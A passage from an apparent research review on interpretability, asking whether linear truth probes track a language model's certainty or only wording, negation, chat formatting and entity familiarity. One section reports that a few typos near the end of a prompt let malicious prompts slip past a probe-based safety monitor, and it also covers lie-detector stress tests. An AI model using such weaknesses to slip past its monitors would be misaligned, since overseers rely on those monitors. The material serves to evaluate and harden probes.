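Most of these experiments present a bare statement, which nothing prompts the model to evaluate. Poulis and colleagues also put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For F0 to F2, the truth directions were then almost perpendicular to those from the bare statements. For arithmetic and counting, the two sets of directions became more similar in the last layers. Requests for a judgment gave similar directions even when they were worded differently, such as by asking whether a statement is "TRUE or FALSE".

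Two controls narrow down the cause. Ending the prompt with a full stop instead of a colon made little difference, so the result doesn't depend on which punctuation mark the probe reads. When the researchers kept the question but dropped "Answer", the directions stayed close to those from bare statements. The question alone therefore doesn't produce the change.

Asking for a judgment also improved transfer from arithmetic to simple facts. The average AUROC on F0 to F2 rose from 0.96 to 1.0 for the A1 probe, and the A2 probe, which had transferred poorly, reached 0.96. In the Gemma models, asking for a judgment mainly improved transfer from the counting tasks. But probes trained on bare statements did much worse on F0 and F1 at some layers when the prompt asked for a judgment.

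Such a change of direction could greatly reduce a score without any loss of certainty. Suppose that truth moves an activation by 5 along the new direction, and that a probe of length 1 trained on bare statements has a cosine of 0.1 with that direction. Truth then adds only 0.5 to the score, which gives a probability of 0.62. Poulis and colleagues report cosines and AUROCs but not the sizes of scores, so their results don't show whether this happens. Their results also don't show whether asking for a judgment narrows the gap between affirmative and negated statements.

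They acknowledge several other limits. They probed only the last token with linear probes, so they could have missed truth that a model encodes nonlinearly or spreads over several tokens. Their probes may follow other features that correlate with the labels, and the results may not hold for larger models or reasoning models. The most important limit for this question is that they did not compare the probes with the models' answers, which would have given an independent sign of certainty.

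### Training on both polarities

The obvious remedy is to train on negated statements as well. If a share n of the training statements are negated, and each set is centred and has equal numbers of true and false statements, the difference of means points along

t_G + (1 − 2n)·t_P

The formula gives the affirmative direction when no statements are negated and t_G when half are. In one of Levinstein and Herrmann's second-round tests, only about 550 of some 16,600 training statements (3%) were negated. At that proportion, the formula keeps 93% of t_P, which may help explain why accuracy stayed low. However, their probe was a neural network, and the formula applies only to a difference of means.

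An even mix corrects the sign of the score more reliably than its magnitude. Along t_G, an affirmative truth scores |t_G|² + t_G · t_P and a negated truth scores |t_G|² − t_G · t_P. If |t_G|² is 4 and t_G · t_P is 1, the scores are 5 and 3, with probabilities of 0.993 and 0.95. The probe labels both correctly, but the scores are equal only if t_G and t_P are perpendicular.

Bürger and colleagues found that t_G and t_P had cosines of 0.98 and 0.97 with the first two principal components, which are always perpendicular. The two directions must therefore be fairly close to perpendicular, but their cosine could be as large as 0.43. If the directions were also equally long, true statements of one polarity could score up to 2.5 times as high as true statements of the other.

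Logistic regression with a weak penalty can remove such a gap by tilting its direction, as it did for famous and obscure places in the earlier example. But it would do this even if the model were less sure of negated statements, because every true statement has the same label, however sure the model is of it. Equal scores after this training are therefore not evidence that the model is equally sure of negated and affirmative statements.

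An additive shift can also remain. Bürger and colleagues noticed that affirmative and negated statements need slightly different boundaries, so their classifier, TTPD, uses a second direction that separates the two polarities. It projects each activation onto this direction and onto t_G, then fits a logistic regression to the two projections. This is the two-input correction from the theory section, which can subtract a shift due to polarity but cannot correct a difference in scale.

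TTPD was right 93.9% of the time on topics left out of training, and its errors show that a shift can remain after training on both polarities. When Bürger and colleagues left out the city statements, TTPD misclassified about 200 of the 1,496 affirmative ones, all of them false. t_G separated the true statements from the false ones perfectly, but the boundary learned from other topics was in the wrong place, so every city statement looked more likely to be true than it should have. TTPD made the same kind of error on negated city statements and negated translations.

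Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that probes trained only on affirmative statements transfer to negated ones on more topics in more capable models. But they measured transfer with AUROC, which depends only on whether true statements score higher than false ones. It would be perfect even if every true statement scored 7 and every false one scored 1, both positive.

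### Whether the gap could be real uncertainty

The calculations so far assume that a model is equally certain about affirmative and negated statements, which may be wrong because even recent models handle negation poorly. Yoon and colleagues asked eight models a question and then its negation. When the models answered the original question correctly, they gave the same answer to the negated one in 37–71% of cases, for example answering "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?". GPT-5.6 Luna did so 52% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 about 40%.

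In the six open models, repetition was more common when the model was more confident in its original answer. We might therefore expect real uncertainty about negated statements to be greatest for the facts a model knows best. Under the association account, we would also expect the scores of these facts to fall the most when negated, because a closer association would subtract more from a negated truth's score. Finding this pattern would therefore not settle which explanation is right.

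Models also have trouble with negation when they judge a text instead of producing an answer. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) compared hallucination detection before and after negation. With two worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on items from HaluEval fell from 0.74 to 0.51 after negation.

But poor answers don't necessarily mean the whole model is uncertain. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and compared the probabilities of a right and a wrong next word. The right word was more probable in 92–97% of the prompts without "not" but in only 45–58% of those with it. Even so, adding "not" made the right word more probable relative to the wrong one in 95–98% of cases.

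Zhou and colleagues traced many of the errors to attention in later layers, which promotes words associated with the negated concept. When they stopped the last token from attending to most earlier tokens in those layers, accuracy on negated prompts rose to 64–69%. A probe on a middle layer might therefore find a clear judgment about a negated statement that the model's answer doesn't reflect. Whether that judgment counts as the model's certainty depends on whether the rest of the model uses it.

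### A measurement that would separate wording from certainty

A researcher can first check whether a probe's probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1. Suppose the probe's log-odds are the sum of a contribution of size 4, which changes sign when the statement is negated, and one of size 3, which doesn't. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" then get 0.999 and 0.27, which add up to 1.27, while "Paris is in Japan" and "Paris is not in Japan" get 0.001 and 0.73, for a total of 0.73. The two sums average exactly 1, so the researcher has to check each pair separately, because averaging hides the discrepancies.

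*Beyond Calibration* (2026) shows how to trace such errors to particular wordings. When exactly one of three labels applies, "not A" means the same as "B or C", so comparing the two isolates the effect of "not". The model Jev gave "A" statements probabilities that were 0.047 too high on average, and "not A" statements probabilities that were 0.007 too high. For a second model, which stated its probabilities in words, the errors were 0.009 and 0.046. The probabilities of "A" and "not A" should sum to 1, and both models' sums were off by about the same amount, but Jev's error came mostly from the affirmative statements and the second model's mostly from the negated ones.

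Incoherent probabilities could still reflect real confusion about "not", so the test also needs evidence from outside the probe:

1. Write each claim with and without "not", such as "Sixty-one is not larger than seventy-four" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-four". Bürger and colleagues found that "smaller than" statements separate along t_G but not along t_P, so the second wording should avoid most of the polarity effect.
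2. Fix a truth direction and boundary using other statements, and record the scores of true and false statements in each wording. As before, the midpoints and half-gaps separate a shift from scaling.
3. Ask the model whether each statement is true, in several ways, and record its errors, the probabilities of its answers and how easily it changes them.
4. Compare the scores of statements with and without "not" for which the model shows the same certainty in step 3.

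Wording is responsible for any gap in magnitude that remains in step 4, but if the gap disappears, the model's certainty could explain it. The two explanations would be easy to tell apart if affirmative statements scored 7 and negated ones scored 1. If those scores were the log-odds that the model is right, the model should misjudge about one affirmative statement in a thousand but more than a quarter of the negated ones. If it instead judged 99% of both correctly, the low score for negated statements would not indicate doubt.

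Step 3 has to cover each wording separately. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports very different accuracy when the same negation is expressed with a prefix, as in "unlikely", rather than with the word "not". The model's answers may also contain the late-layer errors that Zhou and colleagues found, so a problem in producing the answer could look like doubt about the claim in the comparison.

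Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a probe's output counts as a model's belief only if the model uses the information that the probe detects. A researcher could test this by moving the activation of a true affirmative statement along the probe direction until its score falls from 7 to 1, then checking whether the model becomes as hesitant about it as it is about a true negated statement that scores 1. If the model's answers hardly change, the difference between scores of 1 and 7 has little to do with its certainty.

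## Experiments that change wording, spelling or prompt format

"The city of Pzris is in France" and "In France, the city of Paris is" both make the same claim as "The city of Paris is in France." Unlike adding "not", these edits don't change whether the statement is true. If a probe's score measured certainty, such edits could change the score only by making the model more or less certain of the claim. Researchers have tested misspellings, unusual word order, translation, chat formatting and irrelevant sentences placed before the statement.

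### Unfamiliar wording

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest of these tests in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, using ten open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used four datasets: True-False, Azaria and Mitchell's collection of simple statements; MMLU, exam questions in many subjects; OpenBookQA, questions that take some reasoning; and TruthfulQA. For the last three, they turned each question and one of its possible answers into a single text.

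To compare very different edits on one scale, they used perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ]

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token after seeing the tokens before it. If three tokens had probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. If a typo cuts the middle probability to 0.001, the perplexity rises to about 25. High perplexity suggests that the wording is unlike the training text. Haller and colleagues checked this on OLMo, a model whose training text is public. The higher the average perplexity of a version of True-False, the less often its six-token strings appeared in that text (a correlation of −0.69).

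The table shows what happened to True-False in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with invented examples of each edit.

| Edit | Example | Perplexity | AUROC of a non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | "The city of Pzris is in Frnace." | Rises | Falls in proportion |
| Stray punctuation | "The ci,ty of Par.is is in Fra;nce." | Rises | Falls in proportion |
| Unusual word order | "In France, the city of Paris is." | Rises | Falls in proportion |
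| Translation into French or Spanish | "La ville de Paris est en France." | No measurable rise | Falls more sharply |
| Negation, with the labels reversed | "The city of Paris is not in France." | No change | No change |

They separated true statements from false ones with a linear probe, a small neural network (the non-linear probe) and the model's own answer. For the last method, called P(True), they gave the model six worked examples, asked whether each statement was correct or incorrect, and divided the probability of "correct" by the combined probability of both answers. All three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original True-False statements.

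The AUROCs of all three methods fell as perplexity rose. Haller and colleagues fitted a straight line to the AUROCs and reported slopes of −0.43 for the linear probe, −0.46 for the non-linear probe (their appendix swaps these two figures) and −0.64 for P(True). On MMLU, the non-linear probe's slope was −1.76. Haller and colleagues call these slopes standardised, but a fully standardised slope with one predictor can't be steeper than −1, so the units are unclear. The slopes are more useful for comparing methods and models than for working out how far the AUROC fell.

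Translation lowered the AUROC without raising perplexity, which is evidence against unfamiliar wording explaining every drop, though errors by the translation program may have contributed. More familiar topics were not more robust either. In MMLU, questions on American history had a low average perplexity (6.3) and a steep slope (−1.80), while electrical engineering had a high perplexity (19.3) and a slope of only −0.20. But the engineering questions started from an AUROC of 0.64, which left little room to fall, and the history questions were about ten times as long.

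### Falling separation and single scores

Haller and colleagues trained new probes on each altered version of a dataset and tested them on held-out statements with the same kind of edit, so the decline can't be explained by training only on clean text. Even a probe trained on misspelt statements separated true ones from false ones poorly. Training on the edited statements also explains why negation did no harm here, although Levinstein and Herrmann's probes, which were trained on other statements, failed on negated ones.

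Retraining the probe makes the result stronger evidence about the activations but weaker evidence about the size of a score, because scores from separately trained probes have no common unit. We therefore can't compare a statement's score before and after the edit. AUROC compares the scores of true statements as a group with those of false statements, and it can fall for different reasons. In the following invented example, the scores of true and false statements each follow a normal distribution.

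| | Average scores (true, false) | Standard deviation | AUROC | Average distance from the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 2, −2 | 1 | 0.998 | 2.0 |
| Typos halve the gap | 1, −1 | 1 | 0.92 | 1.2 |
| Typos double the scatter | 2, −2 | 2 | 0.92 | 2.3 |

The AUROC falls by the same amount whether the gap between the average scores of true and false statements halves or the scatter within each group doubles. The model looks less certain of most statements if the gap halves, but slightly more certain on average if the scatter doubles, although more of its apparent judgments are then wrong. Haller and colleagues report AUROCs but not score distributions, so their data don't show which happened.

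A more direct test keeps the direction fixed and changes only the wording. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) did this with an "honesty direction" in five models fine-tuned on wrong answers. The direction had an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on the original TruthfulQA questions, but only 0.52 to 0.59 on 106 held-out questions reworded with synonyms, new sentence structures or translation into another language and back. A shift common to all the questions would have left the AUROC unchanged, so the rewording must have reordered the scores. The direction was probably tied to the phrasing of the training questions. This result is more useful as a warning about near-perfect scores on one set of wordings than as a measurement of how ordinary truth directions behave.

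*The Confidence Manifold* reports a much smaller effect. The test used five phrasings of each correct and incorrect answer to the 817 TruthfulQA questions, four of which added an opening such as "To be precise," or "Simply put,". In the part of Qwen2-7B's activation space that best separated correct from incorrect answers, the variance due to correctness was 17 times the variance due to phrasing. Performance fell by 7.2% on the rephrased answers. However, these edits were small, since the words of the answer stayed the same and still came last. The analysis also used directions chosen to separate correct from incorrect answers, which favours a large share of variance for correctness.

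The two studies suggest that the effect depends heavily on how much the wording changes. Adding an introductory phrase preserves most of the signal, but a full paraphrase can make a direction stop working even if it looked perfect before.

### How far the effect of a typo spreads

In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) replaced letters in 100 prompts with neighbouring letters on the keyboard and compared the activations before and after. At the typo, the activations of three models rotated by 43 to 56 degrees on average, while their length hardly changed. Dividing scores by activation length, as discussed in the theory section, would therefore not remove the typo's effect.

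The rotation shrank to less than 15% of its original size within about ten tokens of the typo. David and colleagues then measured the rotation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the end of the user's message, where they apply their probe. For comparison, the activations of two different prompts differ there by 34.6 degrees on average.

The rotation limits how much a score can change. If an activation of length R turns through an angle θ without changing length, it moves a distance of 2R sin(θ/2), so the score from a probe of length 1 can't change by more than that. The last column gives this limit for an activation of length 10.

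| Edit | Tokens from edit to probe | Rotation at the probe | Largest possible change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing space | 10 | 3.4° | 0.6 |
| Neighbouring-key typo | 10 | 4.7° | 0.8 |
| Question mark replaced by full stop | 1 | 7.9° | 1.4 |
| Question mark replaced by slash | 1 | 26.4° | 4.6 |

A large rotation doesn't by itself mean a large change in score, because the change also depends on how closely the movement lines up with the probe. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a movement in a random direction would typically change the score by about 1/64 of the limit, or 0.07 for the slash.

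David and colleagues trained a linear probe to tell malicious prompts from harmless ones, then made an average of 3.3 small edits to each prompt, most of them near the end. The AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.998 to 0.993. The median change in score was about zero for both kinds of prompt, but in the worst-affected 5% of malicious prompts, the score fell by 0.49 or more. These drops reduced the share of malicious prompts the probe caught from 97.4% to 85.4%, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones.

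These shifts appear to be changes in the sigmoid output, which hardly moves when the underlying score is large. The sigmoid also makes it hard to tell whether the underlying score was shifted or scaled. On average, malicious prompts scored lower after the edits and harmless ones higher. This may reflect a general loss of confidence, but it could also happen because outputs that start close to 1 have little room to rise and those close to 0 have little room to fall.

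The probe detected intent rather than truth, so its numbers don't carry over to truth probes. The effect of a typo's position is more likely to, because truth probes also read a single token at the end of a text. If it does, a typo anywhere in a sentence as short as "The city of Paris is in France." could affect the activation at the full stop, since every word is within ten tokens of it. In a longer statement, the same misspelling could change the score less near the beginning than in the last word.

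David and colleagues reduced the effect of the edits by changing which tokens they took activations from. When they added a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the message and trained a probe on the last of those tokens, the edits lowered the detection rate by 0.6 percentage points instead of 12. Averaging the activations of the last 16 tokens limited the loss to 0.9 points, but this worked less well when typos filled the whole message, because most of the averaged tokens were then affected.

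### Chat formatting as an additive shift

Chat models receive text in a template that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Researchers often train truth probes on plain sentences and then apply them to text in a template. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, checked how this affects the probes' scores.

Sturgeon and colleagues trained logistic-regression probes on Marks and Tegmark's statements as plain text. Then they placed other statements from the same source in the user's turn of a chat template and read the activation at each statement's last token. The probes still ranked true statements above false ones, with an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56 of Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 at layer 24 of Qwen 3 8B. They conclude that the template changes the offset of the scores but not the direction, so they compare gaps between groups of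 statements and don't interpret absolute values.

This is the clearest case so far of an additive shift. The paper doesn't report the size of the offset in this check, so I'll assume it is −2 and apply it to the three statements from the first section.

| Statement | Plain text | Sigmoid | In the template | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The city of Paris is in France." | 4 | 0.98 | 2 | 0.88 |
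| "Tiztoutine is a town in Morocco." | 1.5 | 0.82 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| "The city of Chicago is in Canada." | −3 | 0.05 | −5 | 0.007 |

The AUROC is still 1, but the scores now seem to indicate doubt that Tiztoutine is in Morocco and more certainty than before that Chicago is not in Canada. A general loss of certainty would have moved all three scores towards zero.

Sturgeon and colleagues remove such offsets by rescaling, so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. In the example, false and true statements average −3 and 2.75 in plain text, and −5 and 0.75 in the template. The Paris statement then scores 1.22 in both formats, from (4 + 3) / 5.75 in plain text and (2 + 5) / 5.75 in the template. The method needs reference statements in each format. Like cluster normalisation, it could also hide a real change in certainty.

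A pure shift doesn't fully explain Llama's results either. Its AUROC of 0.92 is below the roughly 0.98 that probes reach on text in their own format, so the template must have changed the ranking of some statements. At layers 24 to 30, the AUROC fell to chance. The direction learned from plain text no longer separated true statements from false ones there, and correcting the offset could not have fixed that. Poulis and colleagues found a similar dependence on format when they asked the model for a judgment, and CCS also varied with the prompt template.

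The study does report shifts for another change of format, a system prompt (an opening instruction) that tells the model to play a historical figure. In Llama, simple facts scored 2.38 lower with this prompt than without it, and obvious falsehoods scored 1.99 lower. The change was mostly a shared drop of about 2.2, and the gap between the two groups narrowed by only 0.39. However, these figures come from layer 30, one of the layers where the plain-text probe fails inside the template, so they show how far a prompt can move a projection score but not that it moves a working measure of truth that far.

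Within one template, a truth probe's score also depends on which token it reads. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compared a probe on a statement's last token with one on the end-of-turn marker. Moving to the marker raised performance from 0.628 to 0.900 on a test in which models play characters who deny the facts, but lowered it from 0.982 to 0.923 on a different test.

### Sentences that come before the statement

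Unlike spelling and formatting, context can contain evidence. If a prompt first says that four children are playing in water, a model should become more certain that the children are wet. If a probe measures certainty, its output should rise too, but it should not change when the added sentences are unrelated to the claim.

Schouten and colleagues compared the effect of relevant facts with the effect of irrelevant text. One of their datasets, EntailmentBank, pairs school science questions with relevant facts. A typical prompt asks when New York has its shortest period of daylight, states that December is in New York's winter, and ends by calling one of the answers correct or incorrect. The facts support the right answer and contradict the wrong one. They also replaced the facts with unrelated ones or with strings of random letters. They divided the effect of each replacement by the effect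 of the real facts, so a value of 1 means that the replacement moved the probability as much as the real facts did.

The table shows average probabilities for Llama-2-7B. The probes use logistic regression, each at the layer where it was most accurate.

| Method | Answer alone | After supporting facts | After contradicting facts | Effect of random letters | Effect of unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
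| Probe trained without the facts | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.24 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| Probe trained with the facts | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| The model's own output | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

Real evidence moved the scores in the right direction, even for a probe trained only on prompts without facts in them. An experiment on Llama-2-13B suggests that this was genuine inference. When the researchers moved the activations of the stated facts towards "false" along the truth direction, the probability of the supported answers fell by up to about ten percentage points, and that of the contradicted answers rose. A statement's position along the direction therefore affects the positions of later statements that depend on it.

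But irrelevant text also moved the scores. For the probe trained without the facts, it moved them about as much as evidence did, and for the other probe, about half as much. These comparisons ignore direction, so they don't show whether random letters shift all answers the same way or raise some and lower others, which would hide the effect in an average. In either case, the score of a single statement partly depends on the text before it.

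The other dataset, SNLI, has descriptions of pictures that the model can't see. One probe, a logistic regression trained without descriptions, responded more to the mention of a relevant description than to whether the prompt presented it as correct. Its average score for supported claims, such as "The children are wet", rose from 0.50 to 0.67 when the prompt presented the supporting description as correct, and to 0.71 when the prompt presented it as incorrect. The second increase isn't justified, because denying that children are playing in water is no reason to think that they are wet.

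The right response to a denial is less obvious for EntailmentBank, because its facts are true and a model might reasonably keep relying on a fact it learned in training even when the prompt calls it incorrect. Schouten and colleagues therefore scored the probes against two opposite standards, one in which the model should follow the prompt and one in which it should rely on what it learned in training. A researcher has to decide which standard applies before calling a change in score an error.

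*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that claims a model represents as factual at the start of a conversation can be represented as non-factual by the end, and the reverse. The change mostly affects claims related to the conversation, not general facts. A chat template shifts all scores by the same amount, but this change varies between claims, so subtracting one number from every score would not correct it.

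*Not One Belief* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on 200 trivia questions and then continued the conversation for another turn. In one condition, the average probe score rose by 0.15, while P(True), the model's stated judgment of its answer, rose by only 0.007. Among answers that were wrong both before and after the extra turn, the probe score rose by 0.38 and P(True) by 0.012. If the probe measured the model's certainty in those answers, we would expect P(True) to have risen noticeably too.

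### Whether odd wording makes the model less certain

A lower score on garbled text could still correctly reflect a model's confidence, because garbled text is harder to understand and the model should be less sure of it. Two results give this some support. P(True), which doesn't depend on a trained probe, separated true from false less well as perplexity rose. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) found that typos consistently lower the accuracy of models' answers in Korean.

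Haller and colleagues tested one version of this reply by picking out the MMLU questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly in an ordinary test. If the decline came mainly from questions the model had never known, it should have been smaller for these. The AUROC was higher for the correctly answered questions, as expected, but it fell at least as steeply. The non-linear probe's slope was −0.67 for them and −0.53 for the full set, and for P(True) the slopes were −0.67 and −0.59. (The −0.53 is much shallower than the −1.76 reported earlier for the same model and benchmark, perhaps because the paper uses 11 subjects in some analyses and all of them in others.)

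This rules out ignorance as the main cause, but not uncertainty. The model answered the questions in their original wording, but it may have become unsure of the answers once the text was full of typos. A fairer test would use only questions that the model still answers correctly, and with the same confidence, after the edit.

Comparing the decline of the probes with that of the model's own answers gives another clue. The slopes below are for True-False.

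| Model | Linear probe | Non-linear probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −0.46 | −0.43 | −0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | −0.98 | −1.53 | −0.37 |
| OLMo-2-13B-Instruct | −0.69 | −0.62 | −0.70 |
| Gemma-3-4B-Instruct | 0.00 | −0.07 | −0.08 |

In OLMo-2-13B the three methods declined together, which is consistent with the model itself becoming less able to distinguish true statements from false ones. In the largest Llama model, the non-linear probe declined four times as steeply as P(True). The model could still classify many altered statements that its probe could not, so the probe's decline overstates any loss of certainty in the model. Gemma's linear probe had a slope of almost exactly zero on all four datasets, but this may not mean much, because a probe that never separated true from false could also have a flat slope. Haller and colleagues left the smallest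 Llama model out of one comparison for a similar reason, because its AUROC started at only 0.59.

The reply is weakest where an edit changes the activation that the probe reads but not the model's answer. David and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct "What is the capital of Crance?" The activation at the end of the prompt was 44 degrees from the one produced by the correct spelling, but the model still answered that the user had probably meant France, whose capital is Paris.

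## Comparisons between familiar and unfamiliar entities

Researchers can't vary familiarity as cleanly as wording. A typo changes how a statement is written without changing its claim, but replacing Paris with a place that a model has rarely read about changes the claim, and the model may justifiably be less certain of the new one. Studies of familiarity therefore compare groups of entities, and a difference between the groups could come from how often the model has read about them, how much it knows about them or the names themselves.

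### Errors that come from a strong association

A model can be wrong about someone who appears often in its training data. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Obama's name often appears near Chicago's, so the answer comes from a real association, though Chicago is not his birthplace. A model that gives Portland as the birthplace of the little-known Brenda Johnston has no such association to draw on.

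Cheang and colleagues asked LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 questions about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. They then sorted the wrong answers by how much each one depended on the person's name:

1. Run the prompt normally and record the probabilities of the possible next tokens.
2. Run it again while blocking attention to the name, so that later tokens cannot draw on it.
3. Measure how far the two sets of probabilities differ, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when they are identical.
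4. Call a wrong answer "associated" if the divergence is above the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise.

LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. The proportions depended heavily on popularity, which the researchers estimated from monthly Wikipedia page views.

| Popularity of the person | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
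|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of three groups | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest of three groups | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Among the least popular people, only about 1 error in 100 was associated. Among the most popular, it was 29 in 100.

Cheang and colleagues next trained separate probes for each kind of error to tell it from correct answers. They also tried two simple measures, the probability of the answer and the person's page views. The table gives AUROCs for LLaMA.

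| Based on | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activation at the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Activation at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views did almost as well as the best probe on unassociated errors, although they contain no information about the model. If we treat their score of 0.87 as a floor, as Garg did with wording, the probe closes only about half of the gap to a perfect score. Unassociated errors made up 84% of LLaMA's errors, so a probe could look accurate on an ordinary set of questions mainly by detecting how well known each person is.

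Neither the subject's popularity, measured by page views, nor the probability the model gave the answer distinguished associated errors from correct answers better than chance. The probe's 0.69 on these errors must therefore come largely from something else, which could be a weak trace of truth.

### Why a confident error is the key test case

Suppose a probe gives a high score to the false statement "Barack Obama was born in Chicago." The score would be low if it tracked truth. A high score could reflect certainty, if the model mistakenly believes the statement, or it could reflect familiarity. The table extends this comparison to other cases, using invented examples.

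| Case | If the score follows truth | If it measures certainty | If it measures familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A well-known fact about Obama | High | High | High |
| A confident error about Obama | Low | High | High |
| A wrong guess about Brenda Johnston's birthplace | Low | Near zero | Low |
| A wrong guess about Obama's shoe size | Low | Near zero | High |
| "Tiztoutine has fewer people than France." | High | High | Low |

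Most datasets mostly contain cases like the first and third rows, where truth, certainty and familiarity all predict a higher score for the correct answer. For the confident error, truth predicts a different score than certainty and familiarity do. In experiments by Cheang and colleagues, associated errors largely overlapped with correct answers, so the probes seem to have followed certainty or familiarity more than truth.

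But confident errors cannot separate certainty from familiarity, because the model is certain and the entity is familiar. The sorting procedure may even guarantee this, since blocking the name changes the probabilities a lot only if the model had a clear preference that depended on the name. The last two rows of the table would separate the two, but the study has no such groups.

The study also did not use truth probes on complete statements. It took the activation at the last token of a prompt such as "The name of the father of Barack Obama is", before the model had written an answer. A probe at that point can detect how the model is about to answer, but not how it judges a name that hasn't been given yet. The study also used the last layer, whereas most truth probes use a middle one. A probe on the full stop of a finished false statement might do better.

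Cheang and colleagues report one set of figures that is relevant to the size of the scores. They flagged an answer as an error when a detector's output passed a threshold, and varied the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. If the output is the probability of an error, the results imply the following distribution for the detector trained on associated errors.

| Detector's output | Associated errors | Correct answers |
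|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 30% | 58% |
| Between 0.1 and 0.9 | 26% | 19% |
| Above 0.9 | 43% | 23% |

Most outputs were extreme even though the detector barely separated the two groups. If the outputs were read as confidence, 30% of the errors would be rated at least 90% likely to be correct. If the detector used whole activations, the likely cause is the separability problem from the theory section, because it had only 2,000 training examples in 4,096 dimensions.

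### Probes trained to detect familiarity

Other researchers have trained probes on familiarity directly. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) studied four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The test used 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names for each of four categories: athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each prompt asked who or what the entity was, and the probe was applied at the prompt's last token, before the model began to answer.

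Invented names can differ in length from real ones, so Brzezinka approximately matched their lengths and measured how well token count alone separated the groups. These are the AUROCs for athletes.

| Comparison | Linear probe | Number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Famous and invented | 0.99–1.00 | 0.61–0.68 |
| Famous and obscure | 0.998–1.00 | 0.52–0.69 |
| Obscure and invented | 0.82–0.91 | 0.52–0.64 |

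The comparison of famous and obscure athletes is the most convincing, because all the names are real. The bottom row is a reason for caution, because the models have almost no information about either group, so a pure measure of familiarity should hardly separate them. Part of the signal must come from how the names look, or from weak recognition of some of the obscure names.

A model could also represent famous and invented names differently without being able to describe the famous people accurately. In the smallest model, the probe separated famous athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.99, but the model described none of the 42 famous athletes without a factual error in any of five attempts. The largest model did so for 19. More lenient grading raised these counts to 6 and 33. Brzezinka also trained probes to separate right from wrong answers about the famous athletes. In the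 eight comparisons with enough examples of each, their AUROCs ranged from 0.58 to 0.93 with no consistent pattern.

A probe trained on one kind of person worked almost perfectly on the others, but transfer involving cities sometimes failed badly. In one model, a probe trained on cities had an AUROC of only 0.64 on athletes. The city prompts began "Czym jest" ("What is") and the others "Kim jest" ("Who is"), so Brzezinka tried a neutral opening, "Co wiesz o" ("What do you know about"), for cities and writers. The AUROC for transfer from writers to cities rose to at least 0.999 in all four models, which shows that the template had caused the failure in that direction. For transfer from cities to writers, the AUROC was still only about 0.82 in the two largest models, and Brzezinka has no tested explanation for this. Someone who compared people with places using unmatched prompts could easily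 mistake an effect of wording for an effect of familiarity.

In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) studied the range of familiarity between famous and invented names, using 1,200 real Polish entities, spread evenly over ten levels of Wikipedia page views, and 240 invented ones. For each of twelve models, Brzezinka trained a probe to tell the top three levels from the invented names, then calculated the rank correlation between the probe's scores and page views among the real entities.

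| Model family | Background | Correlation with page views |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik (4 models) | Built for Polish | 0.35 to 0.57 |
| PLLuM (3 models) | Further training on Polish text | 0.28 to 0.36 |
| Gemma-4 (2 models) | Multilingual | 0.09 |
| Qwen3 (3 models) | Multilingual | −0.01 to 0.11 |

The training labels tie the probe to popularity, so some correlation is unsurprising, but they don't guarantee it, because the same procedure gave almost no correlation in Gemma-4 and Qwen3. Further training on Polish text seems to strengthen the correlation, which rose from 0.19 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.36 in the PLLuM model built on it, and from 0.10 in Mistral-NeMo to 0.28 in the corresponding PLLuM model.

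The likely reason is that page views on Polish Wikipedia are a poor guide to what is in a mostly non-Polish model's training data. A truth probe's score could therefore depend on familiarity even if it did not correlate with page views. A classifier given only the letters of the names separated real entities from invented ones with an AUROC of up to 0.786, compared with 0.859–0.934 for the probes. Here too, spelling could account for part of what looks like familiarity.

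### Familiarity and refusals

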